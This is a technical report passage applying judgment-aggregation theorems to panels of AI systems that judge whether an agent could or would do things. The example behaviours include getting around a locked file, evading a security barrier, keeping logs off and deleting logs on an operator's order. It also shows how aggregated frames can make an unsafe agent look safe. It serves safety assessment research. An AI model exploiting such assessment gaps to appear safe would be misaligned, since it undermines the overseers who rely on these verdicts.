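Which of these is better depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm, and on how many of the agents are dangerous.

The wording of any further summary claim matters too. If we add "could do both at once" to the "at least one" agenda, the any-one rule still works, because a judge who accepts the new claim accepts all the others as well. But the rule can fail if we instead add "each of the two is possible, though perhaps not at once", which is true exactly when both single claims are. In the last table, the panel accepts both single claims under the any-one rule because of Systems A and B. No judge accepts the new claim, so the panel contradicts itself. This agenda has the same logical links as the court's agenda when the judges must also say whether at least one requirement is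 met, and Dokow and Holzman showed that only dictatorships remain for that agenda. Nehring and Puppe attribute the problem to the defaults, because the claim that both are true needs a default of "no" and the claim that at least one is true needs "yes".

### Possibility and ability

In everyday speech, "could" often refers to an ability, and abilities may not follow the logic of possibility. The entry on abilities in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Anthony Kenny. Someone with a pack of cards can pick, on request, a card that is either red or black, but can't pick a red card on request, or a black one. So the ability to do at least one of two things doesn't require the ability to do either one in particular.

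If the panel's claims are about abilities in this sense, the majority's answers in the last table are consistent. The remaining links are that a system able to do the first thing, or able to do the second, is also able to do at least one of them. Every minimal inconsistent set therefore has two members, so a panel with an odd number of people can use majority voting.

Kenny also mentions a hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in a lifetime, which shows that hitting it was possible but not that the player has the ability to do so. Similarly, a judge who has seen an agent get past a security barrier once, by luck, might answer yes to a question about possibility and no to a question about ability. Possibility seems more relevant for harms, since a single lucky success may do all the damage. A customer who needs useful work done presumably wants the agent to have the ability.

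Even then, the question may be incomplete. On a view the entry also discusses, whether Jane can ride her bike after someone has stolen it depends on whether we are asking about her skills or her present circumstances. A panel can split in the same way over an agent that knows how to delete files but has lost access to them, because the judges disagree about what the question means rather than about the agent.

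### Which behaviours on a list are possible?

A safety assessment may cover a longer list of behaviours. List's theorem on possible worlds, described earlier, applies to a list of three or more behaviours if everyone agrees that at least one is possible and at least one isn't. In that case, only a dictatorship satisfies unanimity and independence.

List points out that "possible" can be replaced with "permissible" or "desirable", so the theorem also applies to a panel that decides what a system may do. The theorem is mathematically a variant of an older one about groups that decide which of their own members have some characteristic.

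List explains the result with a simpler argument about thresholds. Suppose the panel calls a behaviour possible when at least t of its n judges do.

- *The threshold must not be too high*, or the panel may call nothing possible. Each judge calls at least one behaviour possible, so there are at least n yeses for k behaviours, and some behaviour gets at least n/k of them. If each judge says yes only once and the yeses are spread as evenly as possible, no behaviour gets more than n/k, rounded up. So the panel always calls something possible exactly when t is below n/k + 1.
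- *The threshold must not be too low*, or the panel may call everything possible. Each judge says no at least once, so there are at most n(k − 1) yeses, and some behaviour gets at most n(k − 1)/k of them. So the panel always rules something out exactly when t is above n(k − 1)/k.

Take an agent that comes across a locked file and might stop, ask for access or get around the lock. With three judges and three behaviours, t would have to be both above 2 and below 2. A threshold of 1 guarantees that the panel calls something possible, and a threshold of 3 guarantees that it rules something out. Majority voting, with a threshold of 2, guarantees neither. As with the three worlds earlier, the panel calls nothing possible if each judge thinks that a different behaviour is the only possible one:

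| | Stop | Ask for access | Get around the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | no | no |
| Judge B | no | yes | no |
| Judge C | no | no | yes |
| Majority | no | no | no |

If each judge rules out only one behaviour, and each picks a different one, the panel calls everything possible:

| | Stop | Ask for access | Get around the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | no | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | yes |
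| Judge C | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Each pattern can occur in six ways, depending on which judge gives which row of answers. Majority voting therefore fails in 12 of the 216 combinations.

For two judges and three behaviours, t would have to be a whole number between 1⅓ and 1⅔, and there is none. With more judges or more behaviours, the lower limit is at least as high as the upper one. If there are only two behaviours, exactly one of them is possible, and majority voting works when the number of judges is odd.

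Giving each behaviour its own threshold, for instance a low one for getting around the lock and a high one for stopping, doesn't help. By Dietrich and List's condition, the k thresholds must add up to more than n(k − 1), so that the panel never calls all k behaviours possible. They must also add up to less than n + k, so that it always calls at least one possible. A whole number fits between these limits only if (n − 1)(k − 2) is zero or less, which is never true for two or more judges and three or more behaviours.

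Threshold rules treat all the judges alike, but the theorem also covers rules that give some judges more weight. List proves the theorem by showing that the agenda is strongly connected. If all the behaviours but one are possible, the last one is impossible, and if all but one are impossible, the last one is possible. Yes answers about some behaviours can therefore lead to a no about another, and no answers can lead to a yes, which never happens on the court's agenda.

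### Dropping the constraints

The theorem depends on both of List's constraints. Without the constraint that not everything is possible, the any-one rule works, because every judge calls at least one behaviour possible and so the panel does too. Only the upper limit on t remains, so somewhat higher thresholds can also work. With nine judges and three behaviours, the threshold can be as high as three yeses, and at three, one or two mistaken judges alone can't make the panel call a behaviour possible. The limit falls as the list grows, and with nine judges and nine or more behaviours, a single yes must be enough.

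If we instead keep this constraint and drop the requirement that something be possible, only the lower limit remains. The panel then calls a behaviour possible only if at least seven of the nine judges do, which would be an alarming standard for dangerous behaviours.

If we drop both constraints, nothing links the behaviours. The argument for this is again original, not List's. For any set of behaviours on the list, including the empty set, we can imagine one reachable situation for each behaviour in the set, in which the agent does that and nothing else on the list, and one more in which it does nothing on the list. Then exactly the behaviours in the set are possible. Every combination of yeses and noes is therefore consistent, and a claim can conflict only with its own negation. The panel can set a separate threshold for each behaviour, such as one judge for getting around the lock and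 a majority for asking.

This freedom has a drawback if the developer wants a summary. Suppose the list has three harms, and each of three judges thinks a different one is possible. A majority rejects each harm, so a developer who reads down the list concludes that none of them is possible, although every judge thinks one is. If the panel also votes on "could do at least one of these harms", the claims are linked as they are in the "at least one" agenda. The any-one rule is then the only rule that meets Nehring and Puppe's conditions and treats the judges alike.

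### When the constraints are true of a real system

If a list covers everything the agent might do, at least one behaviour on it is possible. We can make any list complete by adding an entry for "something else". A list of only harms may contain no possible behaviour, because a safe agent could not do any of them.

The constraint that not everything is possible is harder to justify. In List's model, a world can be possible relative to a judge's evidence, and a judge who calls every world possible has ruled nothing out. List excludes this answer because it is uninformative. But an AI system that knows little about an agent should be free to say that it can't rule anything out. List also concedes that demanding an informative answer from the group may be too strict if the judgments are beliefs and not knowledge.

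The constraint could also be a fact about the agent. It matters only if the judges know that some behaviour on the list is impossible but don't know which. If they know which, they can take it off the list, and the constraint no longer links the others. For example, a company might have a policy against giving any one agent all three of the permissions to read private data, open web pages and send messages. The judges may know the policy without knowing which permission this agent lacks.

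A frame can also impose both constraints. In the small frame described earlier, an agent at the start can reach a supervised phase and an unsupervised phase. Suppose that in each phase it responds to a locked file in exactly one way: it stops, asks, or gets around the lock. Across the two phases, it must show at least one of these behaviours and can show at most two. Any set of one or two behaviours could be the right answer, so this is List's agenda, and only dictatorships satisfy unanimity and independence.

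This changes if the agent's response varies at random from run to run, as a language model's usually does. Each phase then covers many situations, and all three behaviours may be possible. The only remaining constraint is that at least one behaviour is possible, so the any-one rule works.

### List's ways out

If both constraints hold, the panel has to give up something else, and List goes through the options. Without unanimity, the panel could issue the same fixed report whatever its members think, which would be pointless. Without independence, it could choose the permitted report that agrees with as many of the judges' answers as possible. List thinks this may be satisfactory if we accept that the verdict on one behaviour depends on answers about others. The panel could also accept a dictator, or let its own report break one of the constraints. List mentions replacing yes-or-no answers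 with probabilities as a more radical alternative, but notes that combining probabilities has its own problems.

The remaining option is to rely on the judges' answers being similar enough. If there is always some behaviour that all the judges call possible, the panel can adopt the rule of calling a behaviour possible only when every judge does. List suggests such agreement is plausible when the answers express knowledge. Suppose the question is what the agent will do in tomorrow's run, and each judge rules out only what it knows won't happen. Then no judge rules out what the agent will actually do, so all of them call that behaviour possible.

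Under this rule, one judge can rule a behaviour out, whereas under the any-one rule, one judge can keep it in. The two rules suit different meanings of "possible". If it means "not ruled out by what I know", two judges who give different answers may both be right, and the one who rules out more knows more. If it means that the agent does the behaviour in some reachable situation, one of them is wrong. Even for tomorrow's run, one judge's answer of "impossible" should settle the matter only if that judge really knows it. A developer who can't tell an AI system's knowledge from its confident mistakes has a reason to prefer the any-one rule, at least for harms.

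## What holds at every later step: the 2026 theorem on purely modal claims

A developer may want to know what is certain at each step of a long run, for example whether an agent's log is sure to be on at its tenth step. One box before a claim means that the claim holds in every situation one step away, two boxes mean that it holds in every situation two steps away, and so on. Nagai and Ono study agendas of such claims. On the frames they describe, claims about a single proposition have enough links that only dictatorships satisfy both unanimity and *positive-negative neutrality*, a condition stronger than independence.

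Every claim in Nagai and Ono's agendas is a string of boxes and diamonds followed by the same proposition p, or the negation of such a claim. The agendas exclude plain factual claims because modal logic includes ordinary propositional logic, so an agenda with both kinds of claim could simply contain the court example. They also exclude "and" and "or", which can link modal claims. For example, the earlier claims that an agent always asks permission, always keeps a log and always does both are linked by the word "both". With these exclusions, any links between claims must come from the frame.

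### A cycle with several starting points

The first frame describes a process with r states arranged in a circle and numbered from 0 to r − 1. From a separate start, the process can enter the circle at any state in a set A. It then has no further choices and moves k places round the circle at each step. For every positive whole number j, the agenda contains the claim with j boxes before p, and its negation. The claim means that p holds at step j, wherever the process entered the circle.

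At step 1 the process is in one of the states in A, and at step j it is in one of the states (j − 1)k places further on. The claim for step j is true if p holds in all of those states. After r steps the process is back where it entered, so the agenda's infinitely many sentences express at most r different claims and their negations.

The smallest case that the theorem covers has r = 4, k = 1 and A = {0, 1}. Nagai and Ono don't apply their theorem to AI systems, but we can imagine an agent that repeats four phases in a fixed order: reading (state 0), editing (1), testing (2) and reporting (3). An operator can start it at reading or at editing. Let p be the claim that the log is on. Three AI systems know how the agent runs but disagree about the log. System A thinks it is on in all four phases, System B only during reporting and reading, and System C only during editing and testing. The panel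 asks them at which steps the log is sure to be on:

| | Step 1 (reading or editing) | Step 2 (editing or testing) | Step 3 (testing or reporting) | Step 4 (reporting or reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| System B | no | no | no | yes |
| System C | no | yes | no | no |
| Majority | no | yes | no | yes |

The majority votes yes for step 2, which means the log is on during editing and testing, and yes for step 4, which means it is on during reporting and reading. Together, these votes imply that the log is always on, but the majority denies that it is sure to be on at steps 1 and 3.

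A judge can hold any of 16 views about the phases in which the log is on, but these lead to only ten rational judgment sets. For example, a judge who thinks the log is never on gives the same four answers as one who thinks it is on only during testing. Three judges can combine these sets in 1,000 ways, and a direct count shows that majority voting fails in 84 of them, about as often as in the court example (six out of 64).

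### The covering test

Nagai and Ono give a test for consistency: a judge's answers are inconsistent exactly when the accepted claims together cover all the states of a rejected claim. To see why, suppose that p holds in exactly the states that the accepted claims mention. This makes all the accepted claims true with p holding in as few states as possible. If a rejected claim is also true, the answers are inconsistent, because letting p hold in more states can't make that claim false.

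One of the paper's examples has k = 3 and A = {0, 1, 2, 3}, and we can take a circle of ten states. A judge may accept the claims for {7, 8, 9, 0} and {3, 4, 5, 6} and reject the claim for {0, 1, 2, 3}, because the accepted sets leave out states 1 and 2. But a judge who accepts the claims for {9, 0, 1, 2} and {2, 3, 4, 5} can't reject the claim for {0, 1, 2, 3}, because the accepted sets together contain all four of its states. These three claims are for steps 4, 5 and 1 respectively, so if p is sure to hold at steps 4 and 5, it is also sure to hold at step 1.

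Nagai and Ono compare this to the doctrinal paradox, where claims are linked by the propositions they share, as "contract and breach" is linked to "contract". Here the links come from shared states.

### The conditions on the frame

The theorem has three conditions:

- The set A contains 0 and k, and all its other states lie between these two.
- The numbers r and k have no common factor apart from 1.
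- The number k is less than a third of r.

Under the first condition, the states for each step begin where those for the previous step end, so neighbouring steps overlap. Nagai and Ono show that the claim for each step then entails the claim for the step before it, given suitable other claims. In the example, "sure at step 2" entails "sure at step 1" given "sure at step 4". In the same way, the claim for step 4 leads to the claim for step 3, which leads to the claim for step 2. Step 5 is the same as step 1, so the claim for step 1 also leads to the claim for step 4.

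The second condition ensures that the steps visit every state and that these links connect all the claims. Without it, the claims may have no links at all, and dictatorship need not follow. Suppose r = 8, k = 2 and A = {0, 1, 2}, so that only the second condition fails. The claims are then about {0, 1, 2}, {2, 3, 4}, {4, 5, 6} and {6, 7, 0}. Each set contains an odd-numbered state that no other set contains, so the accepted claims never cover a rejected one. Every combination of answers is therefore consistent, and a panel with an odd number of members can decide by majority vote.

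The third condition keeps the sets of states short compared with the circle, so they don't wrap round and cover states they were meant to leave out.

Nagai and Ono's second frame has no separate start. From any state, the process can move on by any number of places in A, so its path remains open at every step. They also require that whenever A contains a number a, it contains k − a. The agenda consists of □p, □◇□p, □◇□◇□p and so on. Nagai and Ono prove that □◇□p is true in a state exactly when □p is true k places further on. If □p is true there, then □◇□p is true in the original state, because after any first move of a places the process can make a second move of k − a places and arrive at that point. Each claim in the agenda is therefore true exactly when p holds throughout A, shifted by some multiple of k, and the rest of the argument is the same as before.

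This second agenda is harder to connect with questions a developer would ask. Its second claim is that, whatever the agent does next, it could then move to a phase after which the log is sure to be on. The first frame's claims about what is certain at each step are more natural.

### Neutrality between a claim and its negation

Under positive-negative neutrality, a claim and its negation need the same support. If yes votes from Systems A and C are enough for the panel to accept the claim that the log is sure to be on at step 2, then no votes from the same two systems must be enough for the panel to reject that claim.

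This condition implies independence. Suppose that the same judges accept a claim on Monday and on Tuesday, and that on Wednesday exactly these judges accept its negation. By neutrality, the panel accepts the claim on Monday if and only if it accepts the negation on Wednesday, and likewise for Tuesday. So the panel reaches the same verdict on the claim on Monday and Tuesday, whatever the judges think about other claims.

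Dietrich and List had already studied the condition, under the name *unbiasedness*, in *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation*. The definitions are the same apart from notation, and both papers trace the idea to Kenneth May's 1952 theorem on majority voting. The condition requires the panel to treat each claim and its negation alike, but lets it treat different claims differently. With an odd number of judges, majority voting satisfies the condition, and so does a rule that uses majority voting for some claims and a different judge's opinion for each of the others.

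Dietrich and List prove that unanimity and unbiasedness leave only dictatorships on any agenda that meets the first two conditions of strong connectedness and can't be split into two logically unconnected parts. They need no chain condition. The agendas in Nagai and Ono's theorem meet these requirements, so the step from links to dictatorship follows from the older result. Nagai and Ono don't cite that result and prove the step separately, using an argument about winning coalitions like the one for the general theorem. Their new contribution is to show how a frame can create the links.

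The older result also shows that k need not be less than a third of r. On a circle of three states with k = 1 and A = {0, 1}, the claims are about {0, 1}, {1, 2} and {2, 0}, and any two of them entail the third. Nagai and Ono's third condition excludes this case, but Dietrich and List's theorem covers it.

On the four-step agenda, even unanimity is unnecessary. Without it, a panel might copy one judge's answers but reverse those on some fixed selection of claims. Dietrich and List show that if every such reversal turns some rational judgment set into an irrational one, unbiasedness alone leaves only dictatorships. The four-step agenda meets this condition. For instance, reversing all four answers turns "sure only at step 1" into "sure at every step except step 1", which is a contradiction. These applications of Dietrich and List's theorems are original.

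### A rule without a dictator

If we replace neutrality with independence, the four-step agenda no longer forces a dictatorship. The panel can use a rule under which it accepts that the log is sure to be on at a step only if every judge does. The following argument for this rule is original to this report, not Nagai and Ono's.

Each judge believes that the log is on in some set of phases. An imaginary judge who believes that it is on in only the phases common to all these sets would say that the log is on throughout a step's possible phases exactly when every real judge says so. The panel's answers are therefore the same as the imaginary judge's, so they must be consistent.

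This is the court's cautious rule applied to a new agenda. As before, it satisfies unanimity and independence and has no dictator. In the example, no phase belongs to all three systems' sets, so the panel answers no for all four steps.

Only neutrality fails. Systems A and C accept the claim for step 2 and System B rejects it, so the panel rejects it. If all three systems reverse their judgments, the panel still rejects the claim, whereas neutrality would require the panel to accept it.

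This argument doesn't depend on the circle, so a panel can use the rule for claims of the form "p is sure to hold at step j" on any frame, however many steps the agenda covers. The rule also works for the odd claims on the second frame, because they are also claims that p holds throughout some set of states.

Nagai and Ono write that their results "show that proposition-wise independent aggregation fails" on these agendas. That is too strong, because they have shown it only for independent rules that are also neutral. The gap arises because their chain condition connects only claims without a negation. The general theorem also requires chains, as Dietrich and List define them, from negated claims to claims without a negation. Nagai and Ono's agendas have no such chains. By the covering test, every minimal inconsistent set contains exactly one negated claim, so rejecting one claim never commits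 a judge to accepting another. The same is true of the court's agenda.

Both agendas also meet Dietrich and List's conditions for oligarchic rules, so a panel of three has seven rules to choose from. Under the only one that treats the judges alike, the panel accepts that p is sure to hold only if all three judges do. The panel can't instead accept such a claim whenever a single judge does. Under that policy, a panel of only Systems B and C would accept steps 2 and 4 but reject step 1, which those two steps entail.

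The 2026 paper *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* applies the general theorem to different perspectives on vague language. In that setting, independence is enough to yield a dictatorship of one perspective, without a neutrality condition.

### When the panel must also say what could happen

A natural addition to the questions makes neutrality unnecessary in Nagai and Ono's smallest case too. Suppose the panel must also say, for each step, whether the log *could* be on. The log could be on at step 1 if it is on during reading, editing or both. The agenda now has eight claims and their negations, still about one proposition, and it is strongly connected. This result is original, and five conditional entailments are enough to prove it:

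| Starting claim | Helpers | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Sure at step 2 | sure at step 4 | sure at step 1 |
| Sure at step 1 | none | possible at step 1 |
| Possible at step 1 | possible at step 3, impossible at step 4 | sure at step 2 |
| Sure at step 4 | not sure at step 1, not sure at step 3 | impossible at step 2 |
| Impossible at step 4 | possible at step 1, possible at step 3 | sure at step 2 |

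In the third row, for example, the log is off during reporting and reading because it can't be on at step 4. If it could be on at step 1, it must then be on during editing, and if it could be on at step 3, it must be on during testing. So it is sure to be on at step 2.

Each entailment still holds if we move all the steps in its row forward by the same number, counting step 1 as the step after step 4. Whenever one claim conditionally entails another, the negation of the second also conditionally entails the negation of the first. The first three rows therefore connect all the "sure" and "possible" claims with each other, and likewise all their negations. The fourth row gives an entailment from a claim to a negation, and the fifth gives one from a negation to a claim.

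The remaining condition also holds. The claims "sure at step 2", "sure at step 4" and "not sure at step 1" form a minimal inconsistent set, which becomes consistent if we negate the first two. The general theorem therefore implies that only dictatorships satisfy unanimity and independence.

The cautious rule fails in an example with two judges. Both think the log is on during reporting and reading. One thinks it is also on during editing, and the other thinks it is also on during testing. Both accept "sure at step 4", but only one accepts "sure at step 1", and only the other accepts "sure at step 3". If the panel accepts the first claim and rejects the other two, its judgments imply that the log is off during both editing and testing. But both judges agree that the log could be on at step 2, so by unanimity the panel must accept that too.

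A panel that wants to keep independence and avoid a dictator should therefore ask either at which steps the log is sure to be on or at which steps it could be on, but not both.

### Should "always safe" and "not always safe" need the same support?

Neutrality is easiest to defend when a claim and its negation are of the same kind. In a strict ranking, the negation of "a is better than b" is "b is better than a", so a rule that demanded more support for one of these would favour one of the options. "The agent is always safe" and "the agent is not always safe" are less alike, because the first requires that the agent not fail in any reachable situation, while a single failure proves the second.

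How much this matters depends on the number of situations. To find out whether the log is sure to be on at step 2, a judge has to check only editing and testing, so either answer can rest on a complete check. For an agent that works on the open internet, a judge who answers "always safe" usually means that it has found no failure so far. If another judge has found one, it seems reasonable for that judge's "not always" to outweigh several "always" answers, especially if the judge can show the failure to the others. The case for the cautious rule is weaker if judges can't show what they have found, since an AI system may misread a record or describe a failure that never happened.

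The harm each kind of error would do also matters. Suppose an agent controls a hospital's ventilation, and stopping the agent without good reason is about as dangerous as leaving a faulty one running. Then a panel may have no reason to make one verdict easier to reach than the other, and neutrality is a fair demand.

A panel doesn't have to be neutral to give the same verdict however someone phrases the question. The cautious rule favours possibility over necessity under either phrasing, but its verdict stays the same. If the question is "Could the log be off at step 2?", the panel answers yes when at least one judge does, which is equivalent to its earlier verdict.

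Dietrich and List conclude that in almost all realistic cases, a rule with the usual virtues must favour some claims over their negations. A panel that treats claims and their negations alike can still avoid a dictator by leaving some questions open, and they mention symmetrical supermajority rules as one way to do this. On the four-step agenda, a panel of ten could accept any claim or negation that at least seven judges accept, and take no side otherwise. The results are consistent because no minimal inconsistent set has more than three members, and any three groups of seven judges out of ten have a judge in common. But the panel may not accept everything that follows from the claims it accepts. If seven judges accept the claim for step 2 and seven accept the claim for step 4, as few as four may accept both, and the panel may then leave the claim for step 1 open even though the other two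 entail it.

### Judges who don't share a frame

So far all the judges have agreed about how the agent runs and disagreed only about the log. The links between the claims depend on this agreement. If the agent always starts at reading, for example, each step has only one possible phase. "Sure to be on at step 2" then means only that the log is on during editing, and implies nothing about the other steps. More generally, if the situations follow a single line that never branches or repeats, the claims for different steps are independent. This observation and the following comparison are original to this report.

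| How the agent runs | Links between "sure at step 1" to "sure at step 4" | Majority voting by an odd-numbered panel |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at reading, then follows the fixed order | none | always consistent |
| Starts at reading or editing, then follows the fixed order | steps 1 and 3 entail steps 2 and 4, and the reverse | can be inconsistent |
| Starts at reading or editing, and may repeat any phase before moving on | each claim entails those for earlier steps | always consistent |

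In the last row, the agent may be in either of two phases at step 1, in any of three at step 2, and in any phase from step 3 onwards. The sets of possible phases only grow, so each minimal inconsistent set has two members. For claims about what is sure at each step, the theorem therefore applies only to a process that is unpredictable at the start and then completely regular. Some scheduled programs may run this way, but an agent that decides for itself when to repeat a test does not. Even a small delay that varies from run to run can remove the problem. The links return if the panel instead judges □p, □◇□p and so on, because a process that may repeat any phase before moving on is the smallest case of Nagai and Ono's second frame.

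The panel in the first table accepted the claims for steps 2 and 4 and rejected those for steps 1 and 3. These answers are consistent if the agent always starts at reading and keeps its log only during editing and reporting. So a panel free to choose any frame could publish the majority's answers without contradicting itself. But all three systems judge that the agent can start at two different phases, so the report would fit only an agent that doesn't match any system's judgments.

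When the judges really disagree about which situations can follow which, the panel could try to combine their frames first. Endriss and Grandi (2016) study this kind of problem in *Graph Aggregation*. Each judge submits a graph, a set of points with arrows between some of them, and a rule combines these graphs into one. In a frame, the points are situations, and an arrow means one situation can lead to another.

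Majority voting on each arrow can leave a point with no outgoing arrow even when every judge's graph has an arrow leading out of every point, as one of Endriss and Grandi's examples shows. Suppose three judges agree that something follows testing, but one thinks it is editing, another reporting and the third reading. A majority rejects each arrow, so nothing can follow testing in the combined frame. Every claim about what always follows testing is then true because there is no next step to make it false, including both "the log is sure to be on" and "the log is sure to be off". Someone writing a safety report from this frame could call the agent safe because the judges disagreed about what it would do next.

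The panel could avoid such dead ends by including every arrow that at least one judge accepts. Endriss and Grandi show that if the judges agree about the facts in each situation, this policy preserves every unanimously accepted claim that uses diamonds but no boxes. It may not preserve claims with boxes. Suppose one judge thinks that reading can lead only to editing, and that nothing follows editing. A second judge thinks that editing can lead to testing, but that nothing follows reading. Both accept that the log is on in every situation two steps after reading, because neither thinks any such situation exists. In the combined frame, reading leads to editing and then to testing, so the claim is false if the log is off during testing. The panel then rejects a claim that every judge accepted, which is reasonable if each judge knows about a different part of the route.

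If an arrow means that one situation can lead to another sooner or later, the frame should be *transitive*, which means that if x can lead to y and y to z, then x can lead to z. Endriss and Grandi prove that if there are at least three situations, a rule that decides each arrow separately and always preserves transitivity must be oligarchic, apart from arrows that lead from a situation back to itself. This assumes that the rule includes every arrow that all the judges accept and none that all of them reject. An oligarchic rule includes an arrow only if every oligarch accepts it, so any oligarch can keep a dangerous situation off the list of situations the agent could reach. A developer might prefer to include an arrow whenever at least one judge accepts it, and then add the arrows that transitivity requires. But the panel's verdict on whether x can lead to z would then depend on what the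 judges think about y, so the rule would violate independence.

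## What a system would do if: conditional claims

Developers often want to know what a system would do in circumstances that may never arise. For example, they may want to know whether an agent would delete its log if an operator told it to. Claims about such behavior need an "if", and which claims can conflict depends on what the "if" means.

### Two meanings of "if"

The simplest conditional in logic is the *material conditional*, in which "if a then b" means only that a is false or b is true. Let a be the claim that an operator will tell the agent to delete its log, and b the claim that the agent will delete it. If no operator ever gives the order, "if a then b" is true, and so is "if a then not b". Every answer about how the agent would respond to the order would then be correct, so a test of its response would be uninformative.

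Denying the material conditional "if a, then b" is even odder, because it means that a is true and b is false. So to deny that the agent would obey such an order, a judge would have to predict that an operator will give it.

Dietrich (2010), in *The possibility of judgment aggregation on agendas with subjunctive implications*, argues that people rarely mean the material conditional when they say "if". "If the sun stops shining then we burn" is true as a material conditional, because the sun doesn't stop shining, but in ordinary speech it is clearly false. Ordinary conditionals are usually *subjunctive*, meaning that they concern what happens in situations where the "if" part is true, whether or not the actual situation is one of them.

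Some ordinary "if" sentences work differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) contrasts "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", which is true because somebody killed him, with "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", which is false as far as anyone knows. People investigating a missing file can be sure that if the agent didn't delete it, something else did, but that doesn't tell them whether the file would have survived without the agent.

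The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the best-known account of subjunctive conditionals. On a simple version, "if a were true, b would be true" holds when b is true in all the situations closest to the actual one in which a is true. Adding a detail to the "if" part can therefore turn a true conditional into a false one. For example, it can be true that an agent would refuse an order to delete its log, and also true that it would obey the same order from someone using an administrator's password, because nobody uses the password in the closest situations where someone gives the order. On the rival *strict* account, the conditional covers every relevant situation in which a is true, so the claim that the agent would refuse the order implies that it would also refuse the order given with the password.

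Critics of the first account ask what makes one situation closer than another. The encyclopedia mentions Michael Morreau's argument, based on Arrow's theorem, that several respects of similarity can't be combined into a single measure without problems. The meaning of "would" may therefore involve the same difficulty as combining judges' rankings.

### An order, a deletion and the link between them

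Suppose a panel of three AI systems judges a, b and the conditional that connects them:

| | a: an operator will give the order | If a then b | b: the agent will delete its log |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | yes | yes | yes |
| System B | no | yes | no |
| System C | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's judgments are inconsistent on either reading of "if". In the earlier paper on general logics, Dietrich mentions an unpublished opinion poll that found a similar inconsistency in answers about low birth rates, immigration, and whether low birth rates call for immigration.

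The two readings agree on one minimal inconsistent set:

- a, "if a then b", not b.

The material reading adds two more:

- b, not "if a then b";
- not a, not "if a then b".

(Both lists leave out the pairs of a claim and its negation.) On the material reading, the answers on a and b determine the answer on the conditional, so there are four rational judgment sets. On Dietrich's subjunctive reading there are seven, since only one of the eight combinations of answers is inconsistent. Under this reading a judge may, for example, deny the conditional and deny that anyone will give the order.

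With the material conditional, the agenda has the same logical structure as the court's. The denial of "if a then b" is true exactly when a and "not b" are both true, just as the defendant is liable exactly when there is both a contract and a breach. Therefore, the only independent rules that respect unanimity are oligarchic.

### Which quotas work

For rules that treat the judges alike, the quota condition from earlier gives the same answer. With n judges, the thresholds in each minimal inconsistent set of z claims must add up to more than n(z − 1). Dietrich shows why every consistent quota rule must meet this condition. A claim with threshold m can be rejected by n − m judges and still pass. If the condition fails for some set, the rejections its claims can survive add up to at least n, so each judge can reject one claim from the set without any claim falling below its threshold. The panel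 then accepts the whole inconsistent set, even though each judge is consistent.

Let r, s and t be the thresholds for a, "if a then b" and b. The threshold for a negation is n + 1 minus the threshold for the claim. The three sets then give three requirements:

- For a, "if a then b" and not b: r + s + (n + 1 − t) > 2n, so t is at most r + s − n.
- For b and not "if a then b": t + (n + 1 − s) > n, so s is at most t.
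- For not a and not "if a then b": (n + 1 − r) + (n + 1 − s) > n, so r + s is at most n + 1.

The first and third requirements make t at most 1, so t = 1. The second then makes s = 1, and the first makes r = n. These values meet all three requirements, so on the material reading the only consistent quotas are (n, 1, 1). With these quotas, the panel predicts the order only if all the judges do, but predicts the deletion if a single judge does, which is hard to justify as a way of forecasting.

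On Dietrich's subjunctive reading, only the first requirement remains. With three judges, the quotas (2, 3, 2) meet it, because 2 is at most 2 + 3 − 3. The sum gives the same result, because the threshold for "not b" is 2, and 2 + 3 + 2 = 7, which is more than 6. If the panel accepts both the conditional and a, all three judges accept the conditional and at least two accept a. Those two must also accept b, which is enough for the panel to accept it.

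The same quotas fail on the material reading. The thresholds for b and for the denial of the conditional are 2 and 1, which add up to 3, and consistency requires a sum greater than 3. Suppose two judges accept all three claims and the third accepts only a. The panel then accepts a and b but rejects the conditional, because one dissenter is enough to reject it. These judgments are inconsistent, since the material conditional "if a then b" can't be false when b is true.

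Of the 27 ways to set three thresholds with three judges, ten are consistent on Dietrich's reading. They differ in which claims they make easy to accept:

| Quotas | a | If a then b | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1) | no | yes | yes |
| (2, 3, 2) | yes | no | no |
| (2, 2, 1) | yes | yes | yes |

These are the verdicts for the answers in the first table. Under (2, 3, 2), one sceptical judge can block the conclusion that the agent would obey the order. If obeying is dangerous, a developer may prefer (2, 2, 1), under which a majority decides the conditional and one judge's prediction of a deletion is enough for the group to predict it.

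### When the order comes and the agent obeys

In the example with the dissenter, the panel concluded that an operator will give the order and that the agent will delete its log, but also that the conditional "if an operator gave the order, the agent would delete its log" is false. Whether these conclusions are consistent is disputed. They are consistent in Dietrich's logic, because the conditional covers the actual situation and possibly others, and the agent may disobey in another situation.

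Lewis and Stalnaker both hold that no other situation is as close to the actual one as the actual one itself, so if a and b are both true, "if a were true, b would be true" is true as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* gives an example for each side. Suppose a friend tells you that you would win if you bet on heads. You bet, the coin lands heads, and the friend says, "See, I was right!" This seems a fair remark. But suppose instead that someone flips a fair coin and it lands heads. It sounds wrong to conclude from this that if someone had flipped the coin, it would have landed heads. Lewis and Stalnaker explain the oddness by the conventions of conversation, not by logic.

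Dietrich remarks that other versions of conditional logic would also serve. Some quotas still work under Lewis and Stalnaker's principle, but far fewer. The principle makes "a, b, not 'if a then b'" a second minimal inconsistent set, so s must be at most r + t − n. Since t must also be at most r + s − n, as before, r = n and s = t. Three judges can use (3, 1, 1), (3, 2, 2) or (3, 3, 3), but not (2, 3, 2). This calculation is original to this report. The quotas (3, 2, 2) still look usable, since they decide both the conditional and the deletion by majority.

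The choice between the two logics determines what a tester can prove with a single run. Under Lewis and Stalnaker's principle, if an agent receives the order once and obeys, it is true that the agent would obey in those circumstances. A tester who wants "would" to imply more dependable behavior needs a logic like Dietrich's.

### The agendas that Dietrich's result covers

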